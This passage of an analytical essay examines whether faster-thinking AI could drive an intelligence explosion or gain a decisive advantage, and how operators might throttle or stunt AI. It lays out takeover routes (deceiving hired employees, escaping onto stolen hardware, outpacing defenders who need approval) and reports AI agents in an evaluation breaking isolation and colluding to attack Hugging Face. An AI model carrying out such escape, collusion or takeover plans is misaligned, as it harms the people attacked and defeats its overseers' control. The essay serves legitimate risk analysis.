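times that of one researcher at normal speed. With λ = 0.5, a hundred researchers produce ten times as much as one, while a single researcher who is a hundred times faster produces a hundred times as much.

| λ | Output of 100 researchers at normal speed | Researchers needed to match one who is 100 times faster |
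|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 464 |
| 1 | 100 times | 100 |

λ also determines whether an operator should accept the 2023 forecaster's exchange rate. Replacing every 125 copies with one that is 25 times faster more than doubles research output when λ is 0.5, but cuts it by a third when λ is 0.75. The trade breaks even when λ is two thirds.

Nobody knows λ that precisely. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use 0.75 and cite some evidence that it is above 0.5. They also note that it could be closer to one for AI, because the ten-thousandth copy of an AI is as able as the first. In human research, the most talented people become researchers first, so the average falls as a field grows, and Ekerdt and Wu (2024) find that this explains about half of the apparent effect. But identical copies may be more likely than people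 to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

Having more minds also does not make up for a difference in quality. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves that four world-class players had suggested.

### The argument for infinite speed

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, when he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument was based on speed instead. He argued that AI researchers would take half as long to achieve each doubling of computer speed as they took for the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This wrongly assumes that progress in chips depends only on thinking, when it also depends on factories and production.

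Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found the general condition behind such arguments. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. An AI's ability can become infinite by some date only if the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period, and the improvements add up to more than any fixed limit. He uses Solomonoff's 1985 argument, which has the same intervals as Yudkowsky's, as an example.

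The first condition is strict. If the loops take one year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, a hundred loops take more than five years and ten thousand take almost ten. That total grows without limit, so infinitely many loops can't finish by any date, however large the improvement in each loop. There is also no mathematical singularity if every loop takes at least some minimum time, however short.

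Ord thinks there is almost certainly a minimum. Some feedback loops in AI development take seconds, such as rewriting the software through which a model uses its tools. Improving the first, largest stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements if the slow ones make no progress.

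Progress could still be fast even if each loop takes some minimum time. If each loop doubled an AI's ability and the shortest loop took a month, ability would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord also notes that a constant tenfold acceleration, without any kind of explosion, would produce a decade of AI progress every year. In his model, faster thought helps only by shortening the generation time, and it shortens only the part that the AIs spend thinking. He suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times.

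### Thinking faster with the same chips

A software intelligence explosion would run on existing hardware, so it would not have to wait for new chip factories. AIs would improve the algorithms that train and run AI, and the better AIs would find further improvements faster. Progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled performance. Otherwise, MacAskill and Moorhouse explain, the loop could fizzle out. The first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, which manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on. Based on studies of past software progress, they estimate a roughly even chance that the loop would accelerate.

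But research on algorithms needs experiments, which need chips. A researcher with a new training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster can invent a hundred times as many methods, but the company can't test any more of them with the same chips. The AI also needs chips to run on, which may leave fewer for experiments.

A 2025 thought experiment about a "slow corporation" gives a reason to doubt that a limited supply of chips would hold everything back. It describes an AI company that has fewer researchers than an ordinary one and only a week to do its research instead of a year, but enough extra chips that its total computing time is the same. The company can run as many experiments, but its staff have almost no time to design them or to learn from one round before starting the next. Most people would expect it to achieve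 far less. If losing time to think does so much damage, the argument goes, then gaining time should help a great deal, and a company of very fast AIs should achieve far more than an ordinary one with the same amount of computing.

The conclusion depends on how well thought can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, each experiment needs a fixed amount of thought and a fixed amount of compute, so more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is above 1, plenty of either can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The table uses a standard formula with equal weights on thought and compute, holds compute fixed, and starts output at 1.

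| σ | Output with 50 times less thought | Output with 50 times more thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 16 |

The slow company does badly in every row, but the fast company's gain ranges from nothing to 16-fold. The slow company loses most in the rows where the fast one gains least. Giving thought more weight would increase both the loss and the gain, except at σ = 0, where the weights make no difference. The thought experiment therefore shows that a shortage of time to think hurts a company, but it shows little about how much more time would help a company that already has enough.

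Measurements have not settled the matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on AI companies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, summarises the available estimates as ranging from no substitution to easy substitution, which covers the whole table.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant thought to make scarce experiments more productive. If experiments held up progress, they argue, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best ones and analysing the results. They also test a harsher assumption for technology as a whole, in which extra researchers take on the work that is easiest to share until mostly experiments that must be run one after another remain. Ten million times as much research effort then makes progress only 13 times as fast. Without that bottleneck, if progress scaled with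 research effort to the power λ = 0.75, it would be almost 180,000 times as fast. Their main forecast, a century of technological progress within a decade, needs a tenfold acceleration, and they concede that the case for it is no longer clear under the harsher assumption.

Their model measures research effort as an equivalent number of human researchers. Effort can grow through more copies, better copies or more time for each copy to reason, and the same λ applies to all three. A gain in pure speed therefore counts no more than an equal gain in numbers, which probably undervalues speed wherever experiments can keep up.

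### If insight comes one step at a time

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats making AIs faster as completely different from adding more of them. Liang divides research into routine work, which any number of AIs can share, and insights, each of which depends on understanding the results of the last. If 90% of scientific work is routine, even unlimited help with that part makes science only about ten times faster. Liang uses this limit to explain why Amodei expects AI to compress a century of biology into five to ten years rather than months.

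This tenfold limit applies only while insight proceeds at human speed. Liang acknowledges that an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of successive insights into a few days. The AI would still have to work through every step, so progress that looks fast to people could seem slow to it. In the model, which excludes experiments and other physical work, research would be 1,000 times faster overall if the routine part took no time and insight came 100 times faster.

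That weakens Liang's reassurance that a misaligned AI would show warning signs because it would have to acquire new abilities in sequence rather than suddenly. If a year of development takes less than four days, people would have to notice the signs and act on them within hours. Liang's simulations also assume that insights come strictly in order and do not test this, while Amodei thinks many major discoveries in biology are independent enough to pursue in parallel.

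### An explosion in 49% of simulations

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, used recent data to estimate whether a software intelligence explosion could sustain itself. Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research until AI becomes capable of them. But as AI takes on more tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover them all with the same amount of AI labour unless efficiency also rises.

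For each kind of progress, he calculates how many doublings result from one doubling of total research effort. This number must be above one for progress to accelerate. His central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. In recent years, efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold per year while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold, so the gains have barely outpaced the effort.

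These inputs are all uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. How the results vary with efficiency is more informative than the total. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest progress in efficiency, while 85% of the fastest fifth produced one.

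The model has no term for serial speed. It converts compute into a number of equivalent researchers, so one AI working at 100 times human speed counts the same as 100 working at human speed. If AIs used their efficiency gains to think faster instead of running more copies, they would avoid the penalty for working in parallel. Dividing 1.07 by λ removes that penalty and, with λ = 0.75, gives about 1.4, well above the threshold.

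However, the model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, counting only the compute that runs the AI researchers themselves. Tadepalli says his results do not show when a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion. Leaving out experiments makes an explosion look easier, and it matters most for the fastest thinkers, who would spend the largest share of their time waiting for results.

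## Would thinking faster give an AI a decisive advantage?

Thinking faster would give an AI a decisive advantage only if its plans were good, it could carry them out quickly, and nobody equally fast opposed it. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against everyone else. A company that beats all its competitors but still has to obey a court does not have one.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

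1. An AI will think far faster than people.
2. Speed gives it better plans and quicker action.
3. Human opponents can't respond before it makes its next move.
4. No equally fast defender stands in its way.
5. Therefore the AI gets its way.

### Three versions of the argument

One AI safety researcher tells people that transistors can switch ten million times faster than brain cells fire, then shows them a slow-motion film in which people barely move and asks them to imagine minds that see everyone that way. The film supposedly slows people down 100-fold, though a viewer worked out from the frame rates that the real figure might be 26. To an AI thinking ten million times faster than humans, people would seem as still as plants or rocks, and a civilisation of such AIs would have ten million subjective years in every calendar year. The researcher has tried the argument on about 30 people, and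 those who saw the film spent longer thinking of ways things could go wrong, which shows that the argument is persuasive but not that it is correct.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention advantages besides speed, such as minds that never sleep, copy themselves and think better than people do. But they say that being strongly superior on just one or two dimensions "may suffice for a decisive advantage", and they give the Spanish conquistadors as an example of a group that dominated others through fairly small advantages in technology and planning. The conquistadors did not think faster than the people they conquered. They also had many local allies, and epidemics weakened their opponents, so the example does not show what technology and planning achieved by themselves.

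A Google DeepMind report places speed in a longer list. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, name six advantages of digital minds that grow with more compute:

- They can take in and produce information faster.
- They can think faster, by running steps more quickly or by running more of them in parallel.
- They can hold more in working memory and memorise far more.
- They can move to a better computer.
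- They can make exact copies of themselves, including their memories.
- They can share what they have learned directly with each other.

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless deny that a superintelligence would be all-knowing or all-powerful. Like Amodei, they point out that experiments and construction take time. They admit that such limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Their standard for superintelligence is a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. That standard is mostly about the quality of the work rather than its speed.

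### How large a speed-up does the argument need?

The figure of ten million compares the speed of a transistor with that of a neuron, but even GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode writes only about 225 times faster than people speak. Several people who discussed the slow-motion film thought a ten-million-fold speedup was implausible and a 100-fold speedup was realistic. One of them said the argument still mostly holds at 100.

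At a speed-up factor of 100, people get 3.65 days of thought for every year the AI gets. One critic objected that people could still hide some of their plans from the AI by meeting in person with no electronics nearby. A defender of the argument that speed would be decisive compared this to a war in which one side has only four days a year but can discuss its decisions in a perfectly secure room, and replied that the room would hardly make up for the lost time.

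The analogy assumes that the fast side can use all its days. Suppose each side can make only one move a month, because each move requires shipping equipment. People have a month to prepare each reply, while the AI has the equivalent of more than eight years. The AI will prepare better, but it can't make a hundred moves before people make one. A factor of 100 is therefore enough for the first premise, and the case depends on what the AI can do with the extra time.

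### Would a fast dog understand physics?

Vinge thought that a fast enough prisoner could talk its way out of confinement, but he also gave the best-known reason to doubt that speed alone is enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He added that it might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. On this view, speed lets a mind do more with the abilities it already has but doesn't give it new ones.

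Thinking faster does not always lead to better decisions, as an early chess algorithm shows. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, recount that Alan Turing wrote the algorithm before any computer could run it. It looked only two moves ahead, and working through it by hand took 15 to 30 minutes per move. A computer in 2017 could have chosen each move in under five milliseconds, at least 180,000 times faster, but it would have chosen the same moves.

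To play better, a program has to use the extra time for something new, such as looking further ahead. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking one turn further takes ten times as much work, so a 180,000-fold speed-up lets the program look about five turns further. For many other problems, the work grows this steeply as the problem gets larger. The table shows how much a million-fold speed-up helps a solver that could previously handle a problem of size 50 in the time available.

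| How the work grows with size *n* | Largest size after a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | 50 million |
| In proportion to *n*² | 50,000 |
| In proportion to *n*³ | 5,000 |
| Doubles with each extra unit | 70 |

In the last row, a million-fold speed-up adds only 20 units, because each unit doubles the work and 20 doublings multiply it by about a million. The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI would not suddenly far surpass people, since most interesting problems are much harder than the kind in the first row.

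Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that these growth rates usually describe exact answers to the hardest cases, which people seldom need. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Exact methods can take enormous amounts of work as the list grows, yet researchers have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1.9 million cities, they found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An AI could also change the problem to make it easier, much as putting barcodes on a warehouse floor lets a robot with poor eyesight manage well.

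Gwern also replies that small advantages can have large effects. A racehorse wins by a fraction of a second, and a small edge in choosing each chess move almost guarantees winning the game. The chess program Komodo's 2016 rating implied that it would beat Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, in about 94% of games. Its chance of winning a five-game match would be 99.8%.

These replies show that the table doesn't limit what a fast AI could achieve. But a fast mind would need the ingenuity to approximate or reframe problems. Gwern also points out that people have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and have transformed the planet, even though each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. That advantage came from a larger and differently organised brain, not from faster neurons, so it fits Vinge's view that quality matters more than speed.

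The argument that a dog would not gain human insight by thinking faster is a weak objection when applied to an AI that can already do research at a human level. A thousand years of human thought has produced a great deal of insight, and a system with human abilities would already have those abilities to build on.

### How much does thinking time win in games?

Games are useful evidence because researchers can change a player's thinking time and leave everything else the same. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the expected share of points is

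1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program for two and a half days on one eight-GPU machine, then tested it with different numbers of searches per move. Each search explores a line of play and evaluates the position it reaches.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain | Expected score against the row above |
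|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 69% |

The first hundred searches raise the program from club player to master strength, while the last tenfold increase adds only 137 rating points. Running searches in parallel may explain part of this decline in gains. At the largest setting, the program ran 16 searches at a time to finish sooner, so each chose its line without the results of the others still running. The ratings come from matches against another program, so they are only roughly comparable with human ratings.

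Hidden information seems to reduce the benefit of speed without removing it. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Its developers played versions with different time limits against each other, 10,000 games per match. Doubling the time per move from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second won 56.4% of the points, but doubling it from two seconds to four won only 52.3%. If the rating gains from all six doublings add up, thinking 64 times longer is worth about 207 rating points, or 77% of the points in a match, which is a clear advantage but still lets the slower player win fairly often.

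Better methods can make up for a lot of speed. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that ran a modern chess algorithm on an ordinary computer from 1994 and found that it would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer examining 200 million positions per second to reach that level. Thompson and colleagues also compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points. The figure for Go was 246. Programs also improved in other ways over those years, so these figures do not isolate the effect of speed.

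Diminishing returns do not protect the weaker side once the gap is large enough. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that chess engines could keep improving for many more orders of magnitude of compute but are already strong enough to beat any human. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, the best program in 2021 had a rating 665 points above Carlsen's highest, which implies an expected score of 98% against him, and more speed would hardly change that. If planning against people resembles chess, an AI that is already better than people would gain little from thinking even faster and lose little from being slowed slightly.

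In most real conflicts, unlike in chess, opponents don't wait for each other. *AI alignment via slow substrates* tested a language model at StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides build bases and fight in real time. In earlier research, GPT-3.5 won 11 of 20 games against a "hard" computer opponent when the game paused for the model to think. In real time, it won none. The experimenter then switched to a "very easy" opponent and added delays to the model's average response time of 6.2 seconds.

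| Average response time | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 10 |
| 12 seconds | 10 |
| 18 seconds | 9 |
| 25 seconds | 7 |
| 31 seconds | 2 |
| 37 seconds | 0 |

The model's ability was the same in every row, and the opponent was a simple set of rules. Wins also fell steeply, from nine to two within 13 seconds. Once the model reacted too slowly to replace what it had lost, it could not recover. In one game where it was struggling, it had more than 12,000 unspent minerals and an army made up of 32 workers.

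Ten games per row is a small sample, and the experiment probably exaggerates the disadvantage of being slow. As a commenter pointed out, nobody had trained the model to play at these speeds. A player that knew it was slow would rely on automatic defences and long-term strategy instead of controlling each fight. People facing a faster AI might likewise do better by preparing defences that work without them than by trying to react.

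Google DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, shows that a machine can win without acting faster than human players. Critics said an early version beat professionals through bursts of superhuman clicking. In 2019, DeepMind limited the program to 22 actions in any five seconds, a rate professionals can match, and it still ranked above 99.8% of human players. It had become better at choosing its actions after playing far more practice games than a person could in a lifetime.

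### Acting on fast thoughts

The most common objection to the slow-motion film analogy is that thinking 100 times faster does not make anything else move 100 times faster. The AI's own robots would look as still to it as people do. An AI that controls a military drone can choose targets more quickly and without waiting for an operator's approval, but the drone still has to turn, fly, refuel and undergo repairs. Because a moving object's energy grows with the square of its speed, flying 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times as much energy, and engineers build drones to withstand only normal speeds.

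Defenders of the argument reply that an AI could do a great deal by talking. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human has almost 17 minutes of subjective time in the second before it answers a question on the phone. It could use that time to check facts, consider different replies and hold hundreds of other conversations. It might earn money from online work, found a company and hire employees who believe that their boss is travelling. The employees could then do the physical work that the AI cannot.

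This plan moves at human speed wherever it needs people. Some employees will also tell others about their strange employer, and persuading people at scale attracts attention, which matters if the AI needs secrecy. The reply shows that an AI does not need a body to affect the physical world, but it would do so no faster than a large, well-organised company.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the objection. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they write that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would still have to wait for experimental results.

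But they expect a fast mind to look for ways around whatever is slowing it down. For example, it could design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, and use it to direct laboratory work without waiting for people to carry out each instruction. It could also take its ten best guesses about an unknown and build a device that works whichever of them is true. They cite the Human Genome Project as a historical example, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget after researchers improved their methods.

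Many capable people looked for ways to speed up the project, and it still took 13 years instead of 15, although most of the mapping took place in the last two. The radio-controlled bacterium would remove many delays, but someone would first have to create it in a laboratory at ordinary speed. So a fast AI would probably depend on slow people and slow machines for a long time at first.

### When opponents can't react in time

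In financial markets, speed already decides who wins some trades. The economist Eric Budish and two colleagues studied brief differences in price between a fund that tracks American shares and a contract on the same shares. The first trader to notice a difference can buy the cheaper one and sell the other for an almost certain profit. These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only seven by 2011, but the profit from each stayed about the same.

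A trader who reacted in 20 milliseconds would have won most of these races in 2005 and lost most of them in 2011. Traders won by being faster than other traders, all of whom were already far too fast for a person to compete with. The winners made money but did not take over the markets. Whoever runs an exchange can also control how much traders gain from speed. Budish and his colleagues proposed removing the advantage by collecting orders and matching them all together every tenth of a second.

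People also make worse decisions when they have to hurry. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) found that players short of time do especially badly on complex decisions, and so tend to choose safer moves. A fast opponent could therefore gain both by planning better and by forcing people to respond before they are ready.

Computer networks are the clearest test outside games, because attacking them takes little physical action. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

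The research organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. A person checking one message or file per minute, eight hours a day, would need 146 working days to check them all.

The agents had finished a week before their developer identified them, which supports the third premise. But it is hard to tell how much of that week was due to fast thinking, since intruders working at human speed can also go unnoticed if nobody is looking in the right place. The number of agents probably mattered at least as much as the speed of each one. The attack also gave them no decisive advantage, because OpenAI could still move to contain them once it knew what had happened. It later paused some of its training.

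A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gives a sense of how much time defenders might have. The test simulates a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model that also took 20 hours would have no speed advantage. If every part of the attack became ten times faster, it would take two hours, and at 100 times it would take 12 minutes. But if a tenth of the 20 hours were spent waiting for other computers to respond, the attack would take at least two hours however fast the model could think.

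Gwern's point about small advantages also reverses in a long attack. A player who wins 94% of games is almost certain to win a match, because the player can lose some games and still win overall. An attacker who must complete 32 steps, with a 94% chance of success at each, succeeds only 14% of the time if any failure ends the attempt. Raising the chance at each step to 99% raises overall success to 72%. Extra time to check each step could therefore help the attacker more than finishing sooner.

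### Would fast defenders cancel the advantage?

The strongest objection to the argument is that the AI would also face other AIs. By the time one AI can think 100 times faster than a person, banks, governments and software companies will probably run similar systems to protect themselves. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argued that an AI which escaped onto ordinary computers would be "effectively dead", because it would run slowly while the AIs hunting it had specialised hardware.

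Defenders have other advantages. They own the systems they defend, so they can look for and repair weaknesses before anyone attacks, and they don't need to hide. Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper AI to lead both attackers and defenders to use much more of it.

But equal speed doesn't guarantee equal results. Suppose the attacker needs *A* hours of thinking at human speed and *a* hours of unavoidable waiting, while the defender needs *D* hours of thinking and *d* hours of waiting. If both think *s* times faster than a person, the attack takes

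*A*/*s* + *a*

and the defence takes

*D*/*s* + *d*.

As *s* grows, both sides' thinking times shrink towards zero, and the side with less waiting wins. For example, an attack might need 20 hours of thinking and no waiting, while the defender needs five hours to understand it and prepare a response, plus an hour for a manager to approve the response. Without any speedup, the defender finishes first. If both sides think fast enough, the attacker finishes first, because the approval still takes an hour.

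| Speed of both sides | Attack | Defence | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 20 hours | 6 hours | Defender |
| 10 times faster | 2 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes | Defender |
| 15 times faster | 1 hour 20 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | Neither |
| 100 times faster | 12 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | Attacker |

The rows differ only in how fast both sides are. The defender starts well ahead but ends up losing because of a one-hour delay that mattered little at lower speeds. If the attacker also had to wait two hours for the target's computers, the defender would win at every speed.

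This gives institutions a strong reason to let their AIs act without approval. In the example, a defender authorised in advance would always finish in a quarter of the attacker's time. But false alarms would then shut down working systems before anyone could object, and the people relying on the defence would have to trust an AI they could no longer follow. Institutions could instead slow the attacker down, as an exchange does when it matches orders at fixed intervals. If a bank holds every large payment for a day, its staff have a day to stop a theft, however fast the thief thinks.

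The objection also fails if the defenders' AIs are much weaker. A new model normally runs first inside the company that built it, on some of the best hardware available. If such a model turned against its developers, the AIs protecting everyone else would be older models. If the new model thought 100 times faster than humans, a three-month lead would give it 25 subjective years of preparation. The defending AIs would have the same 25 years if they ran as fast, but they would be less capable.

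AI defenders might also refuse to stop an attack. If most institutions use copies of a few models, a flaw in one model's goals could affect both the attacker and many of the defenders. The Hugging Face incident gives some reason for concern, because more than half of the agents joined the attack even though their developer had intended them to work separately. But nobody had assigned the others to stop it, so their behaviour shows little about how real AI guards would act.

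Fast defenders are therefore most useful when they run on hardware at least as good as the attacker's, are allowed to act before it can react, and do not share its goals. An AI that escapes onto rented or stolen computers will often face such defenders, but a developer's newest model running in the developer's own data centre may not.

### From winning contests to getting its way

An AI that defeated every digital defence could steal money, copy data and disable systems in minutes. To gain lasting control over everyone, it would also have to stop people from recovering, and it would need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips. These come from power stations, mines and factories where millions of people work. Until robots can replace those workers, an AI that harms them also disrupts its own supplies.

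An AI could try to control people instead of replacing them, through threats, bribes or dependence on its services. This can't be ruled out, since human rulers have dominated large populations without thinking any faster than their subjects. But rulers depend on the cooperation of officials and soldiers, who have to be persuaded repeatedly at the speed of human conversation. An AI that could talk to all of them at once would have an advantage no ruler has had. That advantage comes from the number of conversations it can hold, so a thousand copies thinking at human speed could provide most of it.

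The largest gap in the argument on both sides is that neither has established how long the AI would depend on people. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes assuming a given number of AIs, their speed and the machines they control, then estimating how long they would need to develop a particular technology. It says almost nobody is doing this. Without such estimates, it is reasonable to believe either that a fast AI would need human workers for only a few months or that it would need them for decades. If it needed them for decades, its speed would give it a powerful means of attack, but it would still depend on the people it attacked.

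## Can the people who run an AI slow it down?

The people who run an AI can slow it down or stop it as long as it runs only on hardware they control. A model can't produce a token until a processor has done the arithmetic, so whoever controls the processors controls how fast it thinks. It is harder to choose a speed that makes the AI safer without making it useless, and to keep to that speed while competitors sell faster systems.

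### Four ways to hold an AI back

Throttling an AI means deliberately slowing it down or giving it less compute. An operator can slow each line of thought, cap the thinking allowed per task, run fewer copies, or halt the system.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model at 54 tokens per second, the standard speed of GPT-6 Astra, and each copy writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning per task. The table shows what happens if the company cuts one of these numbers to a tenth.

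| Measure | Time per task | Reasoning per task | Tasks per hour, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3 minutes | 10,000 tokens | 19,400 |
| A tenth of the speed | 31 minutes | 10,000 tokens | 1,940 |
| A tenth of the reasoning | 19 seconds | 1,000 tokens | 194,000 |
| A tenth of the copies | 3 minutes | 10,000 tokens | 1,940 |
| Halt | | none | 0 |

Slowing each copy of the model makes each step of its reasoning take longer. The copy keeps its knowledge and can still follow a long chain of reasoning, so it reaches the same answers, but later.

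With a cap on reasoning, the company completes ten times as many tasks per hour, but the model fails at problems that need a longer chain of steps than the cap allows, such as the path-finding puzzle that Mirtaheri and colleagues designed.

Running fewer copies of an AI reduces the total work they do, but each remaining copy is as fast and thorough as before, so one that could outwit a person in conversation still can.

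Halting a model stops all its computation, but only while the halt lasts. The weights stay in storage, and if the operator has saved the work in progress, the model can resume from the token where it stopped.

An operator may have to combine these measures, because more of one resource can make up for less of another. If the operator slows every copy tenfold but runs ten times as many, the copies do the same total work. And if a copy can save notes and continue from them in its next task, a cap on each task only splits a long chain of thought into pieces.

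Slowing down an AI can affect a project more than speeding it up by the same factor. In the two-year laboratory project described earlier, where half the time went on thinking, researchers who thought ten times faster saved about 11 months. If they thought ten times more slowly, they would need ten years for the thinking and one for the experiments. When thinking takes up a share *p* of a task and becomes *k* times slower, the whole task takes

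(1 − *p*) + *pk*

times as long. The experiments limit how much time fast thinking can save, but nothing limits how much time slow thinking can cost.

### How much restriction is enough?

Bostrom called deliberate restrictions on an AI's abilities "stunting". A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists stunting among four ways to control what an AI can do. The others are confining the AI, giving it incentives to behave well, and setting tripwires that reveal dangerous behaviour. According to the summary, Bostrom thought people must have such controls in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to restrain afterwards.

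According to a participant in the reading group's session *Superintelligence 13*, he also warned that the right amount of stunting is hard to find. An AI stunted too little might still be able to improve itself until it is dangerous, while one stunted too much would be useless. Another reader of the book was more hopeful, because an operator can restrict speed, memory, information and output separately, and for each skill. This gives the operator more ways to find a workable setting, but also more combinations to test.

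The forum post *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* suggests giving an AI slower processors and less memory from the start, instead of building a superintelligence and then restraining it. The post acknowledges that nobody knows how much computing power is enough, or where "above human level" ends and dangerous superintelligence begins.

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed keeping an AI's hardware and speed near human levels. They took the name "artificial stupidity" from the deliberate mistakes that programmers build into chatbots and video-game opponents to make them seem human or beatable. According to *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), a review of approaches to AI safety, the fear behind the proposal is that an AI that far outperformed people might become impossible for them to understand and then turn on them.

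The 2018 paper recommends several limits:

- The AI should perform no more operations per second than a brain does, which the paper puts at 10¹⁷ at most.
- Its storage should stay below 10 gigabytes, because more would hold an offline copy of Wikipedia.
- Its working memory should hold only a few items at a time, as a person's does.
- It should take at least 100 milliseconds to process a complex image.
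- It should take longer over decisions with more possible outcomes. People's decision times rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of equally likely options, so the AI would need about twice as long to choose among 64 options as among eight.

Some of these limits would constrain today's language models only loosely. Llama 3 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token, so a computer running at 10¹⁷ operations per second could use it to generate about 700,000 tokens per second, spread over many conversations. Even at Erdil's lower estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second, it could generate about 7,000 tokens per second.

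The storage limit is much stricter. It would rule out Llama 3 70B, which occupies 140 gigabytes, and every leading model whose size is known. But it would not make an AI slow. The model on Taalas's chip would fit within 10 gigabytes, and the company claims it generates 17,000 tokens per second.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognised that hardware limits are not enough. Evolution may not have found the most efficient way to think, so an AI could achieve more than a brain with the same number of operations. It could also think at human speed but with much deeper insight. They therefore wanted to limit its software too, including by banning it from rewriting its own code and giving it a set of human biases. For example, an AI with the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long things will take, would supposedly fail to plan a takeover.

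That is a weak safeguard, since people with the same bias have planned successful coups. The paper also argues that the AI could not talk anyone into removing its limits, because it would be no more intelligent than a person. But people of ordinary intelligence often deceive each other. The paper concedes that an AI so heavily restricted might not have general intelligence at all, and that the design offers no way to make a superintelligence safe.

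In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a new kind of limit, on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model predicts text equally well at five tokens per second and at 750, so a limit on perplexity alone would not restrict its speed or the number of copies. The other tests OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity would have to cover both.

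### Slowing a model so that its overseers can keep up

The experimenter who slowed down a language model in StarCraft II was testing part of a more ambitious proposal. The proposal treats speed and quality as separate parts of an AI's total intelligence, so an operator could reduce that total by lowering speed alone. If every process in Einstein's brain were slowed, he might have taken 40 years instead of ten to produce the same theory of relativity. People, or weaker AIs that run faster, would have more time to check each step of a slowed AI's work.

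The proposal builds on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, in which a person working with many copies of a trusted AI supervises the training of a slightly more capable one, and the process then repeats. Yudkowsky doubted that such a large group would reliably keep its members' goals. The proposal would instead give the overseer a speed advantage, which might avoid relying on a large group.

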